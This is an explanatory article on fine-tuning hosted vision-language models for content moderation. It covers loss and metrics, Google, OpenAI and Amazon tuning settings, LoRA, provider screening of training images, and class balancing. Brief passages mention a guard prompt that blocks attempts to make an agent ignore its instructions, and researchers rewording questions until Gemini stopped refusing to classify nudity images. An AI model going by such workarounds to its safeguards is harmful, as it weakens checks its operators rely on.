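# Supervised fine-tuning of proprietary multimodal models for content moderation: data, hyperparameters and safety settings

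## What it means to fine-tune a hosted model for moderation

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Social networks receive more material than people can review, so software does much of the finding. General-purpose AI models that read both images and text are now an option for this, and companies including Google, OpenAI and Amazon have let customers train such models further on their own examples. A customer might supply a few thousand images, each with the decision a human moderator reached. The customer then gets a version of the company's model that should label new images as the moderators would.

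A hosted model is a proprietary model that customers can use only through the provider's service. They send inputs and receive outputs, but the provider keeps the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

### Moderation as classification

To a programmer, moderation is a classification problem in which each item, such as a photograph, a meme with its caption or a video, gets a label from a fixed list. The label can be a yes or no, or it can name the harm. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) reports that the social network Bluesky mainly applies nine labels, including "porn", "graphic-media", "self-harm" and "rude". Whether a label is correct depends on the platform's policy, and policies are long. The same paper gives word counts of 3,014 for Bluesky's and 26,298 for Meta's.

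*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025), defines the task formally. The model receives an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The operator picks a threshold and flags every item whose probability reaches it. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless posts. Liu and colleagues found that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the final answer bunches near 0 or 1, because the written reasoning often already contains the conclusion. Adjusting the threshold then changes few decisions. If a service returns only a word, the operator has no score to compare with a threshold.

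The models that do this for images are vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and answer in text. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn images into tokens in the same sequence. In Google's tuning service, an image at the low-resolution setting takes up 64 tokens on Gemini models up to version 3, according to Google Cloud's *Image tuning*. For video, the simplest approach is to send a series of still frames. In *Advancing Content Moderation*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) sent one frame in ten and asked the model to answer with one word, either "violence", "fighting" or "normal".

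### From prompting to fine-tuning

AlDahoul and colleagues used zero-shot prompting, in which a model classifies from instructions alone, with no worked examples or further training. Its performance depends heavily on the instructions. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only Bluesky's label descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1, a score that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, by up to 25%. A fine-tuned model that outperforms a model prompted with only a list of labels may therefore do no better than the original model would with a longer prompt.

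Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model, called the base model, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For moderation, the input is an image with an instruction, and the correct output is the label the model should produce. Google Cloud lists image moderation among the uses of its service.

During training the model reads the input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then changes the weights so that the correct token becomes more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss, which for one example is

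$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image with its instruction, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the correct label, $y_{<t}$ are the label tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the set of trainable weights. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives this as the standard loss, averaged over the training data. *LoopVL* (2026), which describes a vision-language model, uses the same expression but divides by the number of answer tokens.

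The sum includes only the label's tokens, so the model's predictions of the picture or the instruction do not affect the loss. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early recipe for training such models, used the same restriction. If the label is one token long, the sum has one term. A base model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 on that example (with natural logarithms), and raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.11.

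Customers cannot watch a provider compute any of this, and the figures on the provider's dashboard need careful interpretation. *OpenAI finetuning metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to work out what OpenAI's reported loss and accuracy measure. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of about 6,000 short conversations in which the answer was a colour, with the colours in equal proportions. The reported numbers matched the standard loss only if two hidden tokens, which the model nearly always predicts correctly, were counted along with the visible answer. A model guessing at random between two labels would then show an accuracy of 0.83, because it would get all three tokens right half the time and two of the three right the other half. A moderation team could easily mistake that model for a decent classifier. The experiments covered only one-token answers, so the distortion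 for longer labels is unknown, though it should shrink as the visible answer grows.

When an OpenAI fine-tuning job finishes, the customer receives a model ID to use in later requests, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. The same guide says that OpenAI is winding down the platform. New users can no longer access it, and existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months. Google Cloud describes the output of its tuning jobs as a new model that combines the original with newly learned parameters, usually a small added set called an adapter.

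An operator can put a moderation policy in a prompt instead of training a model on it. Google Cloud recommends fine-tuning when the answer should be a specific word or phrase, and when the desired behaviour is hard to describe in a prompt. Moderation plausibly fits both descriptions, since a platform's past decisions contain judgements that nobody wrote down. However, the training examples reflect the policy at the time people labelled them. When the rules change, the operator of a prompted model edits the prompt, but the operator of a fine-tuned model may need new labels and another training run, as Majumdar and colleagues point out.

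### Moderating posts and guarding a chatbot

The word "moderation" also covers the neighbouring task of checking a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* gives a sample prompt for each task. In the first, Gemini guards an AI agent and decides whether to block an input. The examples of unsafe inputs include attempts to make the agent ignore its instructions, requests to criticise the operator's brands, and homework questions, which break no social network's rules. Gemini is told to answer "safe" when in doubt. In the second, Gemini classifies content under harm types such as hate, harassment and violence, and returns a yes or no with the type of harm. This would cover a hateful meme even if it contained no instruction to an agent.

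Skill at detecting unsafe prompts and AI-generated answers does not reliably carry over to moderating social media posts. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned for the first task, on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. It reached an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on. Llama Guard was using its own list of harms while Scout was given Bluesky's policy, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but Llama Guard reached only 0.24 when given the same policy. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were unsafe, so these scores are imprecise, but Llama Guard also trailed on two other sets of 1,000 posts where violations were much more common. Fine-tuning on labels from a related task can therefore leave a model worse at moderation than its base model.

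### Measuring a moderator

To see how the usual scores work, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 posts violate the policy, and a classifier flags 80 of those and 45 harmless posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violates policy | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which concerns the EU's law on online platforms, connects each score with a right. Low precision means a platform takes down legitimate posts and so interferes with freedom of expression, while each missed violation is a failure to act against discriminatory content.

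F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example it is 71.1%. F2 treats recall as twice as important as precision. Under the general formula documented for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.fbeta_score*, it is five times the product divided by the sum of recall and four times precision, which gives 76.2%. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019), on detecting disturbing cartoons, uses F2 on the grounds that letting sensitive material through does more harm than blocking something innocent. A platform worried about silencing its users could reasonably judge that wrongful blocking does more harm.

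Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is 93.5% in this example, but a classifier that labels everything harmless would score 90% without finding any violations. Macro F1 separates the two classifiers more clearly because it is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The harmless class in the example has a precision of 97.7%, a recall of 95% and an F1 of 96.3%. Averaging that F1 with the 71.1% for violations gives a macro F1 of 83.7%. The classifier that labels everything harmless has an F1 of 94.7% on harmless posts and zero on violations, so its macro F1 is about 47%.

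Two different formulas are called macro F1. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that some researchers average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the invented example this gives 84.0%, which is trivially different from the other formula's result, but in extreme cases the two results can differ by as much as 50 percentage points.

A larger problem is that scores depend on the share of violations in the test set, so a score from a balanced set is a poor guide to performance on live traffic. AlDahoul and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 800 videos, half of them violent, and measured precision and recall of 95.5% each, with false alarms on 4.5% of the harmless videos. Suppose the error rates were the same on a platform where 2.7% of videos were violent, which was the share of unsafe posts in the random Bluesky sample. Of 10,000 videos,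 the model would correctly flag about 258 and wrongly flag about 438, for a precision of 37%. Macro F1 would also fall. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) attributes macro F1's dependence on class shares to precision, and concludes that the metric does not strictly treat all classes equally.

Violations are scarce in live traffic, which makes testing on it difficult. On the random posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's own moderation system, for an F1 of 0.22. Gemini 3.5, with zero-shot prompting, had lower precision (0.55) but much higher recall (0.67), for an F1 of 0.60. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured the Bluesky system's precision on 1,000 posts that it had flagged, a sample with many violations, and got 0.837. For recall it used a random sample and got 0.222, nearly double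 the 0.12 that Majumdar and colleagues found. With about 27 violations in a sample, that gap amounts to roughly three posts.

All of these scores require a label for every item, or a rule for items without one. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderation without training, counts each abstention as a miss for the item's true class. Hosted models are likely to leave some items unlabeled, because moderation requires them to process the material that the provider's safety filters are meant to block. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to turn off Gemini's filters for this work. AlDahoul and colleagues found that, even with the adjustable filters set to block nothing, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to classify some images in their nudity tests until they reworded the question.

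## The fine-tuning service and the settings it exposes

Suppose a platform wants to fine-tune a Gemini model on 500 five-minute videos that its moderators have marked "violent" or "acceptable". Google's service is a convenient example of how a fine-tuning job runs because it accepts video and is still open to new customers.

### From a file of examples to a working model

The team puts the videos in Google's cloud storage and writes a JSONL file, a text file in which each line is a training example containing a video's address, a written instruction and the label the model should produce. In *How to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 using videos via Vertex AI*, Nawhal and Hu (2025) of Google Cloud recommend defining every label in the instruction and specifying the output format. They add that requests to the finished model should match the training examples, so the team has to settle the instruction's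 wording before training.

Google Cloud's *Video tuning* limits each example to one video and each file to 100 MB. A video can last up to 20 minutes at low resolution and five minutes at the higher settings. A 20-minute video fits into 100 MB only if it averages about 0.67 megabits per second or less, so for long videos the file size may be the tighter limit. The service drops videos that are too long, and the job fails if this would remove more than 10% of the dataset. Google suggests cutting large files into pieces. For moderation, each piece then needs its own label, because a 20-minute video labelled violent may contain only one violent minute.

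OpenAI uses a similar file for images. Its *Vision fine-tuning* allows up to 50,000 examples with images, with at most ten images per example and 10 MB per image. OpenAI scans the images before training and excludes any that show people, which is a serious obstacle for most moderation work.

The team can add a validation file, separate from the training file, with examples the model does not train on. The service plots loss and accuracy on both files while the job runs. For Gemini 2.5, Google Cloud caps the validation file at 5,000 examples, and a file with more than 1,000 can be at most 30% of the size of the training set.

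The team then picks a base model, a region and any settings it wants to change, and starts the job. By default, the service saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Each checkpoint gets its own endpoint, the address to which a program sends requests, so a five-epoch job gives the team five models to compare.

Nawhal and Hu recommend the checkpoint at which the validation loss has levelled off. That is a weak guide for moderation if the validation examples come from live traffic, where violations are so rare that the average loss mostly reflects harmless posts. A team that cares about macro F1 would do better to calculate it for every checkpoint on the validation examples. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation that offers exact match, two text-overlap scores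 and grading by another model. When each item has one label, average exact match is the same as accuracy.

Once the model is in use, the team may want to force every answer into a fixed format, which Google calls controlled generation. Google Cloud warns that this can make a tuned model worse, because training does not apply the same constraint. Without controlled generation, the team's own code has to handle any answer that is not on the list of labels.

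The team can later start another tuning job from the tuned model or one of its checkpoints, with more epochs or new examples. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* suggests doing this to keep a model up to date. This approach could save work after a small policy change, though the model will already have been trained on the old labels.

Amazon splits training and deployment between two services. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes ready-made training recipes that run in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform. The customer then imports the trained model into Bedrock, where applications can call it. A model trained with an adapter runs on demand, while one trained by updating all its weights needs reserved capacity.

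Google charges for training by the token, counting the whole dataset once per epoch. From Gemini 3 onwards, calls to a tuned model cost 1.5 times the base model's price, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Whether fine-tuning makes moderation more expensive therefore depends on how much text it removes from the prompt. Bluesky's policy is at least 3,000 tokens long, so sending it to a base model with a 256-token image takes roughly 3,300 tokens. If a tuned model needs only a 50-token instruction, the request takes about 300 tokens, which at the higher price cost as much as 460 base-model tokens. For a 20,000-token video, the tuned model is more expensive, costing the equivalent of about 30,000 base-model tokens against 23,000 for the base model with the full policy. These figures exclude the model's answer and any discount for repeated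 text.

### Who can still fine-tune

Image fine-tuning at OpenAI will have lasted a little over two years. OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) made it available to all paying developers in October 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives three dates for the closure:

- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start.
- On 2 July 2026, organisations that had not called a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too.
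- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs.

Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models and recommended an ordinary base model, GPT-5.4 nano, as the replacement. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the only model in OpenAI's image guide, has no shutdown date in OpenAI's list, whose latest entry is from July 2026.

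Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, an employee posting as davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could train those two models until at least "2026-09-31", presumably meaning 30 September. That date has passed, but it was only a minimum, so training may still be open. New customers had to join by 31 March 2026. Tuned versions of both models stop running on 31 March 2027, so a model trained now would last less than four months. The post does not mention images.

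Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Training runs in the United States or the European Union, so a platform that has to keep users' images elsewhere may be unable to use the service.

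Tuning becomes available some time after the model itself. Customers could not tune Gemini 3.8 Flash until eleven weeks after it became generally available, and the release notes list no tuning for Gemini 4, which Google began releasing in October. A moderation team may therefore have to choose between a tuned model and a newer one that it can only prompt.

Much of Google's detailed tuning advice concerns Gemini 2.5, whose status is unclear. Google Cloud gave 16 October 2026 as the earliest retirement date for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and it blocks new tuning one month before a model retires. A customer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, mentions a notice from Google that 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October. Another customer, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, found a retirement date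 of 20 October on one Google page and no shutdown date on another. A new project has little reason to start on Gemini 2.5. Google discontinued Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite on 1 June 2026.

The table combines Google's and OpenAI's 2026 positions with Amazon's as of July 2025.

| | Google | OpenAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Nova Lite, Nova Pro; Nova Micro for text only |
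| Training inputs | Text, images, video, audio, documents | Text, images | Text, images, video |
| Settings described | Epochs, learning rate multiplier, adapter size, media resolution | Image detail | Adapter or full fine-tuning |
| Left unstated | Batch size, underlying learning rate, which weights the adapter modifies | The image guide lists no training hyperparameters | The announcement lists no hyperparameters and refers customers to its recipes |
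| New customers | Yes | No, since 7 May 2026 | Yes, as of July 2025 |

### Epochs, batch size and learning rate

The model needs enough epochs to learn the labels, but too many can make it overfit, which means that it fits the training videos so closely that it gets worse on new ones. The usual sign of overfitting is a validation loss that rises while the training loss is still falling. Nawhal and Hu give five epochs as the default for about 500 videos, and recommend more for a smaller dataset and fewer for a larger one. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes one or two epochs as typically sufficient, but only for supervised fine-tuning that prepares the model for a second stage, in which it trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

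Within each epoch, the service processes the examples in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. In its simplest form, one adjustment is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - m\,\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is again the set of trainable weights, $b$ is the batch size and $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The gradient $\nabla L_i$ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $m$ is the learning rate multiplier. Providers may well use a more complex rule, but these quantities have the same roles in it.

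A smaller batch size gives more adjustments per epoch, but each is noisier because it is based on fewer examples. With 500 videos and five epochs, a batch size of 16 gives about 156 adjustments, and a batch size of 64 gives about 39. If violent videos are rare, many small batches will contain none.

Google lets customers set $m$ but not $b$, and its tuning guides give no value for $\eta$. Nawhal and Hu suggest a multiplier below 1 if the model is overfitting and above 1 if it is underfitting, meaning that it does poorly even on the training examples. A customer who sets the multiplier to 0.5 knows that the steps are half the recommended size, but not how large they are. Because the recommended values depend on the size of the dataset, the type of media and the length of the examples, two teams that both report a multiplier of 1 may have trained at different learning rates.

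Customers may be able to estimate the batch size from the step number listed with each checkpoint. Google's sample output shows step 10 after the first epoch and step 20 after the second, which is ten steps per epoch. If a step is one update of the weights, the batch size is approximately the number of training examples divided by the steps per epoch. For 500 examples and ten steps per epoch, that would be 50.

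### Adapter size

Google's service leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter. The method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A language model consists largely of matrices, big tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. If $W$ is one of these matrices and $x$ is its input, LoRA changes the output from $Wx$ to

$$y = (W + BA)x$$

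$W$ stays fixed while training adjusts the two smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 2, $A$ has 2 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 2 columns. Together they have

$$2 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 2 = 16{,}384$$

weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in $W$. The total grows in proportion to the rank, reaching 65,536 at rank 8 and 131,072 at rank 16, which is still less than 1% of $W$.

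The rank also limits the corrections the adapter can make. $A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to two, and $B$ expands those two into a correction to the output. For every input, the correction is therefore a mixture of the same two patterns. Training determines the patterns and which inputs produce them. A higher rank allows more patterns, which might matter more for a policy with many kinds of violation than for a yes-or-no question, but this is a guess from the mathematics, and one model contains many such matrices.

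Nawhal and Hu confirm that Google's "adapter size" is this rank. They give a default of 8 for Flash models and expect that most customers will not need to change it. Google Cloud allows 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no more than 8 for 2.5 Pro. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks, but needs more data and takes longer to train.

The number of weights that a Gemini job trains is unknown, because Google's guides don't specify which matrices get adapters or how large they are. (The 4,096 above is only an illustration.) The guides also don't specify whether the part of the model that turns images into tokens gets adapters. If it doesn't, fine-tuning can teach the model to interpret those tokens but can't recover details missing from them.

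Amazon also offers full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. AWS recommends it for datasets of tens of thousands of records, far more than the 500 videos in the example.

### Media resolution

Media resolution controls how many tokens represent an image or a video frame. For video, Gemini 2.5 uses 64 tokens per frame at low resolution and 256 at medium or high. Assuming one frame per second, a five-minute video has 300 frames, or 19,200 tokens at low resolution and 76,800 at medium or high. Over five epochs, the 500 videos would take 48 million tokens at low resolution or 192 million at the higher settings, not counting the text. Google Cloud reports that tuning is about four times faster at low resolution, which is consistent with using a quarter of the tokens.

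The two length limits allow the same number of tokens, since twenty minutes at 64 tokens per frame uses as many as five minutes at 256.

Google provides much less information about accuracy. Nawhal and Hu recommend low resolution, which they describe as comparable for most applications, and say medium resolution may do slightly better where subtle visual cues matter, but they publish no scores. Moderation involves both cases, since a street fight can fill the screen while a hate symbol may be a small badge on a jacket. Higher resolution also doesn't help detect events that fall between frames. At one frame per second, an event that lasts half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame.

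Google Cloud uses the high resolution setting for still images by default, at 256 tokens plus another 256 for each extra view of the image that the system creates. Video defaults to low, so a team that works with both should set the resolution explicitly. Every example in a Gemini 2.5 video dataset must use the same resolution setting. From Gemini 3 on, each image or video can have its own, so a team could reserve the higher setting for memes with small captions. Nawhal and Hu recommend testing the model at the same resolution setting used in training.

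OpenAI's equivalent is the detail setting. At low detail, OpenAI shrinks every image to 512 by 512 pixels and represents it with 85 tokens. This lowers the cost of training but could make a caption in small type unreadable.

### Thinking

Recent Gemini models can reason in writing before they answer, a step Google calls thinking. The examples in supervised fine-tuning contain only the final label, so the model learns to go directly from the video to the label. Google therefore recommends turning thinking off for tuned tasks, or setting it as low as possible, to improve results and save money. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, setting the thinking budget to zero turns it off.

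Gemini 3 models have thinking levels instead. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the minimal level amounts to no thinking for most queries, though the model may still think a little on complex tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash defaults to medium, so an operator who forgets to change the level will run the tuned model in a mode it wasn't trained for. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite defaults to minimal, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. That model also ignores any temperature the customer sets. Temperature controls the randomness of answers, and researchers often set it to zero so that repeated runs agree more closely.

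Turning thinking off could hurt on borderline posts, where a moderator has to weigh a rule against its exceptions. For such tasks, Google offers reinforcement learning fine-tuning as an alternative, which the release notes announced in preview on Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026. The model writes several attempts at each example, including its reasoning, and a scoring rule chosen by the customer rates them from -1 to 1. For moderation, the rule could check whether the answer matches the human label. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Google Cloud suggests a few dozen to a few hundred prompts for this method, compared with hundreds to thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning. The drawback for moderators is that written reasoning leaves little room to adjust the threshold, as Liu and colleagues found.

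### What supports the defaults

Google advises customers to run their first job with the default hyperparameters, because it chose them through benchmarking. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* likewise recommends, in its sample code, leaving epochs, adapter size and learning rate multiplier unset. Google's tuning guide does not include the benchmark results, so customers cannot tell from it whether the benchmarks included content moderation.

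Some published evidence comes from an older model and a very different task. Ghinea, Corbeanu and Dumitran (2025), in *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 11,347 text-only Romanian biology questions from school olympiads and medical school entrance exams. Google AI Studio let them choose the batch size and the number of epochs. The table shows the share of single-answer test questions that each of their nine tuned models answered correctly. The untuned model scored 0.668.

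| | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 16 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.738 | 0.752 |
| Batch size 32 | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| Batch size 64 | – | – | 0.733 | – |

Every tuned model beat the original by at least six percentage points, but there is no clear trend among the settings. Five epochs gave the best result with a batch size of 16 and the worst with 32. The run with the fewest weight updates (about 355, with a batch size of 32 and one epoch) and the run with the most (about 3,550, with a batch size of 16 and five epochs) differed by less than one percentage point.

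The differences are also small enough to be due to chance. If the test set has the same mix of question types as the whole dataset, it contains about 590 single-answer questions, and the best model answered only 14 more of them correctly than the worst. The standard error of each score is then nearly two percentage points. Ghinea and colleagues list one result for each combination of settings, so readers can't tell how much two identical jobs would differ.

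Fine-tuning helped more on two harder question formats. Accuracy rose from 0.419 to between 0.608 and 0.642 on questions where one letter stands for a combination of answers, and from 0.406 to between 0.464 and 0.533 on questions with any number of correct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model, scored 0.733 on single-answer questions without fine-tuning, equal to some of the tuned models. It scored 0.585 on questions with any number of correct answers, higher than any of the nine tuned models.

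These results suggest that choosing between two and three epochs isn't worth much effort when there are thousands of text examples. They are much weaker evidence about 500 videos, where overfitting is a greater risk. The experiments also did not compare learning rates, adapter sizes or media resolutions. Measuring how those settings affect moderation would require similar runs on labelled images or videos, scored by macro F1.

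Google's recommendations are therefore not all equally well supported. Turning thinking off follows from how the training works, and the extra cost of higher resolution can be calculated, but neither fact shows which choice classifies violations better. The five epochs and the rank of 8 may reflect careful benchmarking, but they are only conventions until someone tests them on moderation data. A multiplier of 1 means accepting Google's undisclosed learning rate. A team that can afford a few extra jobs could first run the default job two or three times to see how much the results vary. If identical jobs differ by two points of macro F1, a one-point gain from a larger adapter is very weak evidence that the larger adapter is better.

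## Training data: size, balance, labels and the provider's screening

### What providers let in

A moderation team may struggle to get its examples accepted. OpenAI scans training images and excludes those that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. Nudity, violence, self-harm and bullying nearly always involve people, so few images of them pass. The images that remain mostly show text, objects and symbols, such as a screenshot of a threat, a pistol on a table or a spam advertisement.

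The scan also distorts the remaining data. If a team has 1,000 images, half of them violations, and people appear in 90% of the violations and 50% of the harmless images, removing the images with people leaves 50 violations and 250 harmless images. The share of violations falls from 50% to about 17%. Repeating the remaining violations can restore the share, but not the kinds of violation that were removed. The tuned model then has to classify live posts full of people without having trained on any images of people. The base model already recognises people, so some of the training might carry over, but a team would have to test that.

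OpenAI applies the rule broadly. In wguo6358's forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI employee confirmed that cartoon characters count as people, which rules out a large share of memes. wguo6358 lost almost 80% of a set of industrial site pictures, apparently because they accidentally included human faces. Another developer in the thread reported about 100 false positives in 22,000 images. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a developer lost 1,730 of 9,443 examples and said nearly all of them were plant photos. OpenAI's message grouped people and faces with broken links and invalid formats, so the scan may not have caused every loss.

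Customers can't easily check their images in advance. A developer pointed out in *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* that OpenAI's public moderation tool has scores for violence and sexual content but none for faces or people. After screening, OpenAI gives the reasons for skipping images but doesn't identify them, so a team may be unable to say which examples its model trained on. The OpenAI employee said in the same thread that if OpenAI blurred faces instead of skipping the images, customers would be surprised more often by a tuned model's poor performance. OpenAI did make exceptions for customers whose use cases it had reviewed, and the employee stressed that nobody could buy one.

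A separate check can stop the whole fine-tuning job. According to the error message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, the job was stopped either because too many examples violated OpenAI's usage policies or because of an attempt to train the model to produce such content. A hateful meme correctly labeled "hateful" has a harmful input and a harmless output, and it is unclear from the message whether harmful inputs alone can stop a job. The developer had checked the file with OpenAI's own moderation model and found nothing objectionable, and OpenAI had accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

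On Azure, Microsoft screens fine-tuning data for OpenAI's models for the kinds of material that moderation models need as examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The job fails if the scan finds any of these above a set severity. Customers can't change that threshold, even if they have permission to relax the filters on a finished model. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote that their organisation had this permission and was building a classifier, but the job failed because the validation file contained violent examples, which Ayala called essential to the application.

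Microsoft also skips images of people, faces and CAPTCHAs, and it stops the job if it skips more than 200 images. Hassan K (2025), in *Training file*, lost about a third of a dataset of engineering documents and equipment photos to skipping. The service classed 889 files as not being images and 131 as CAPTCHAs, and found faces or people in only seven. A moderation dataset could easily contain enough images of people to exceed the limit.

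The screening can change from month to month. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) resubmitted files that had trained a model a month earlier, and the service now classified most of the images as CAPTCHAs. Microsoft and OpenAI also test the finished model for harmful answers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model failed OpenAI's test after an earlier one had passed with the same data, seed and settings. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to prevent this. A model that only outputs a label should have little trouble with such a test, but a team can't assume that a job that succeeded once will succeed again.

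Google's and Amazon's documentation is less restrictive. Google Cloud's video tuning guide names content moderation as a use, and neither it nor Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* lists any excluded subjects. One of Google Cloud's sample training answers describes a man in a denim jacket standing on a road, an image OpenAI would have skipped. AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2* also lists no excluded subjects. Amazon has fine-tuned Nova Lite on moderation data, though only text, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova*, a repost of an Amazon article. Approved customers can relax some of Nova's content controls, but AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) discusses processing and generating content and doesn't mention training data.

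Either company could still screen data without documenting it. Before paying to have thousands of examples labeled, a team could test for this by running a small fine-tuning job that includes its most graphic material.

### Limits on size and format

The limits that Google and Amazon do document concern size and format.

| | Google | OpenAI | Amazon Nova 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | At least 100 to 500 recommended | At most 50,000 with images | 8 to 20,000, with at least 200 per task recommended |
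| Video | One per example, up to 100 MB and 5 or 20 minutes, depending on resolution | Not supported | One per example, up to 50 MB and 15 minutes |
| Excluded subjects | None listed | People, faces, children, CAPTCHAs | None listed |

Amazon and OpenAI both allow up to ten images per example, each up to 10 MB. An unofficial copy of a Google guide, *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*, gives a maximum of 300,000 examples with media, though this figure may be out of date.

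Google fails a job that would drop more than 10% of the examples, which limits losses across the whole dataset but not within a rare class. If 50 of 500 videos are violent and all 50 are long livestreams, the service can drop every violent video and still run the job, because 50 is exactly 10%. A team should therefore count the examples left in each class.

The training file also accepts a start and end time for each video, so an example can be just the 20 seconds in which a fight breaks out. The label then describes what the model sees much more precisely, but the platform would have to cut the videos it moderates into similar pieces to match the training examples.

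Amazon doesn't allow a dataset to combine images and videos, so a platform that moderates both needs separate datasets. A job also fails if a prompt contains certain reserved strings, including "User:" and "Assistant:". People often paste chat logs into posts, so a moderation team should search for these strings and rewrite them.

### Balancing the classes

When violations are rare, a model can achieve a low average loss by answering "harmless" nearly every time. Oversampling counteracts this by repeating examples of the rare class in the training data. Google's tuning settings don't include class weights, but repeating examples has the same effect, because an example that appears nine times counts nine times in the loss.

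If 100 of 1,000 labelled images violate the policy, including each violating image nine times balances the classes at 900 images each. A study of Arabic memes also used ninefold oversampling. The training file grows from 1,000 to 1,800 examples, so training costs about 80% more on a service that charges by the token. Over five epochs, the model is trained on each violating image 45 times, which makes it more likely to memorise those images.

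Oversampling violations also raises the probability the model assigns to a violation. The loss is lowest when the probability of a label matches how often that label is correct for similar items in the training data. If moderators judged 20 of 100 similar, ambiguous images to be violations, a well-trained model should give each image a 20% probability of being a violation. If each violation instead appears nine times in the training data, the group has 180 violations and 80 harmless images, so the model learns a probability of 180/260, or about 69%.

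The general rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. With $k$ copies of each violation,

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

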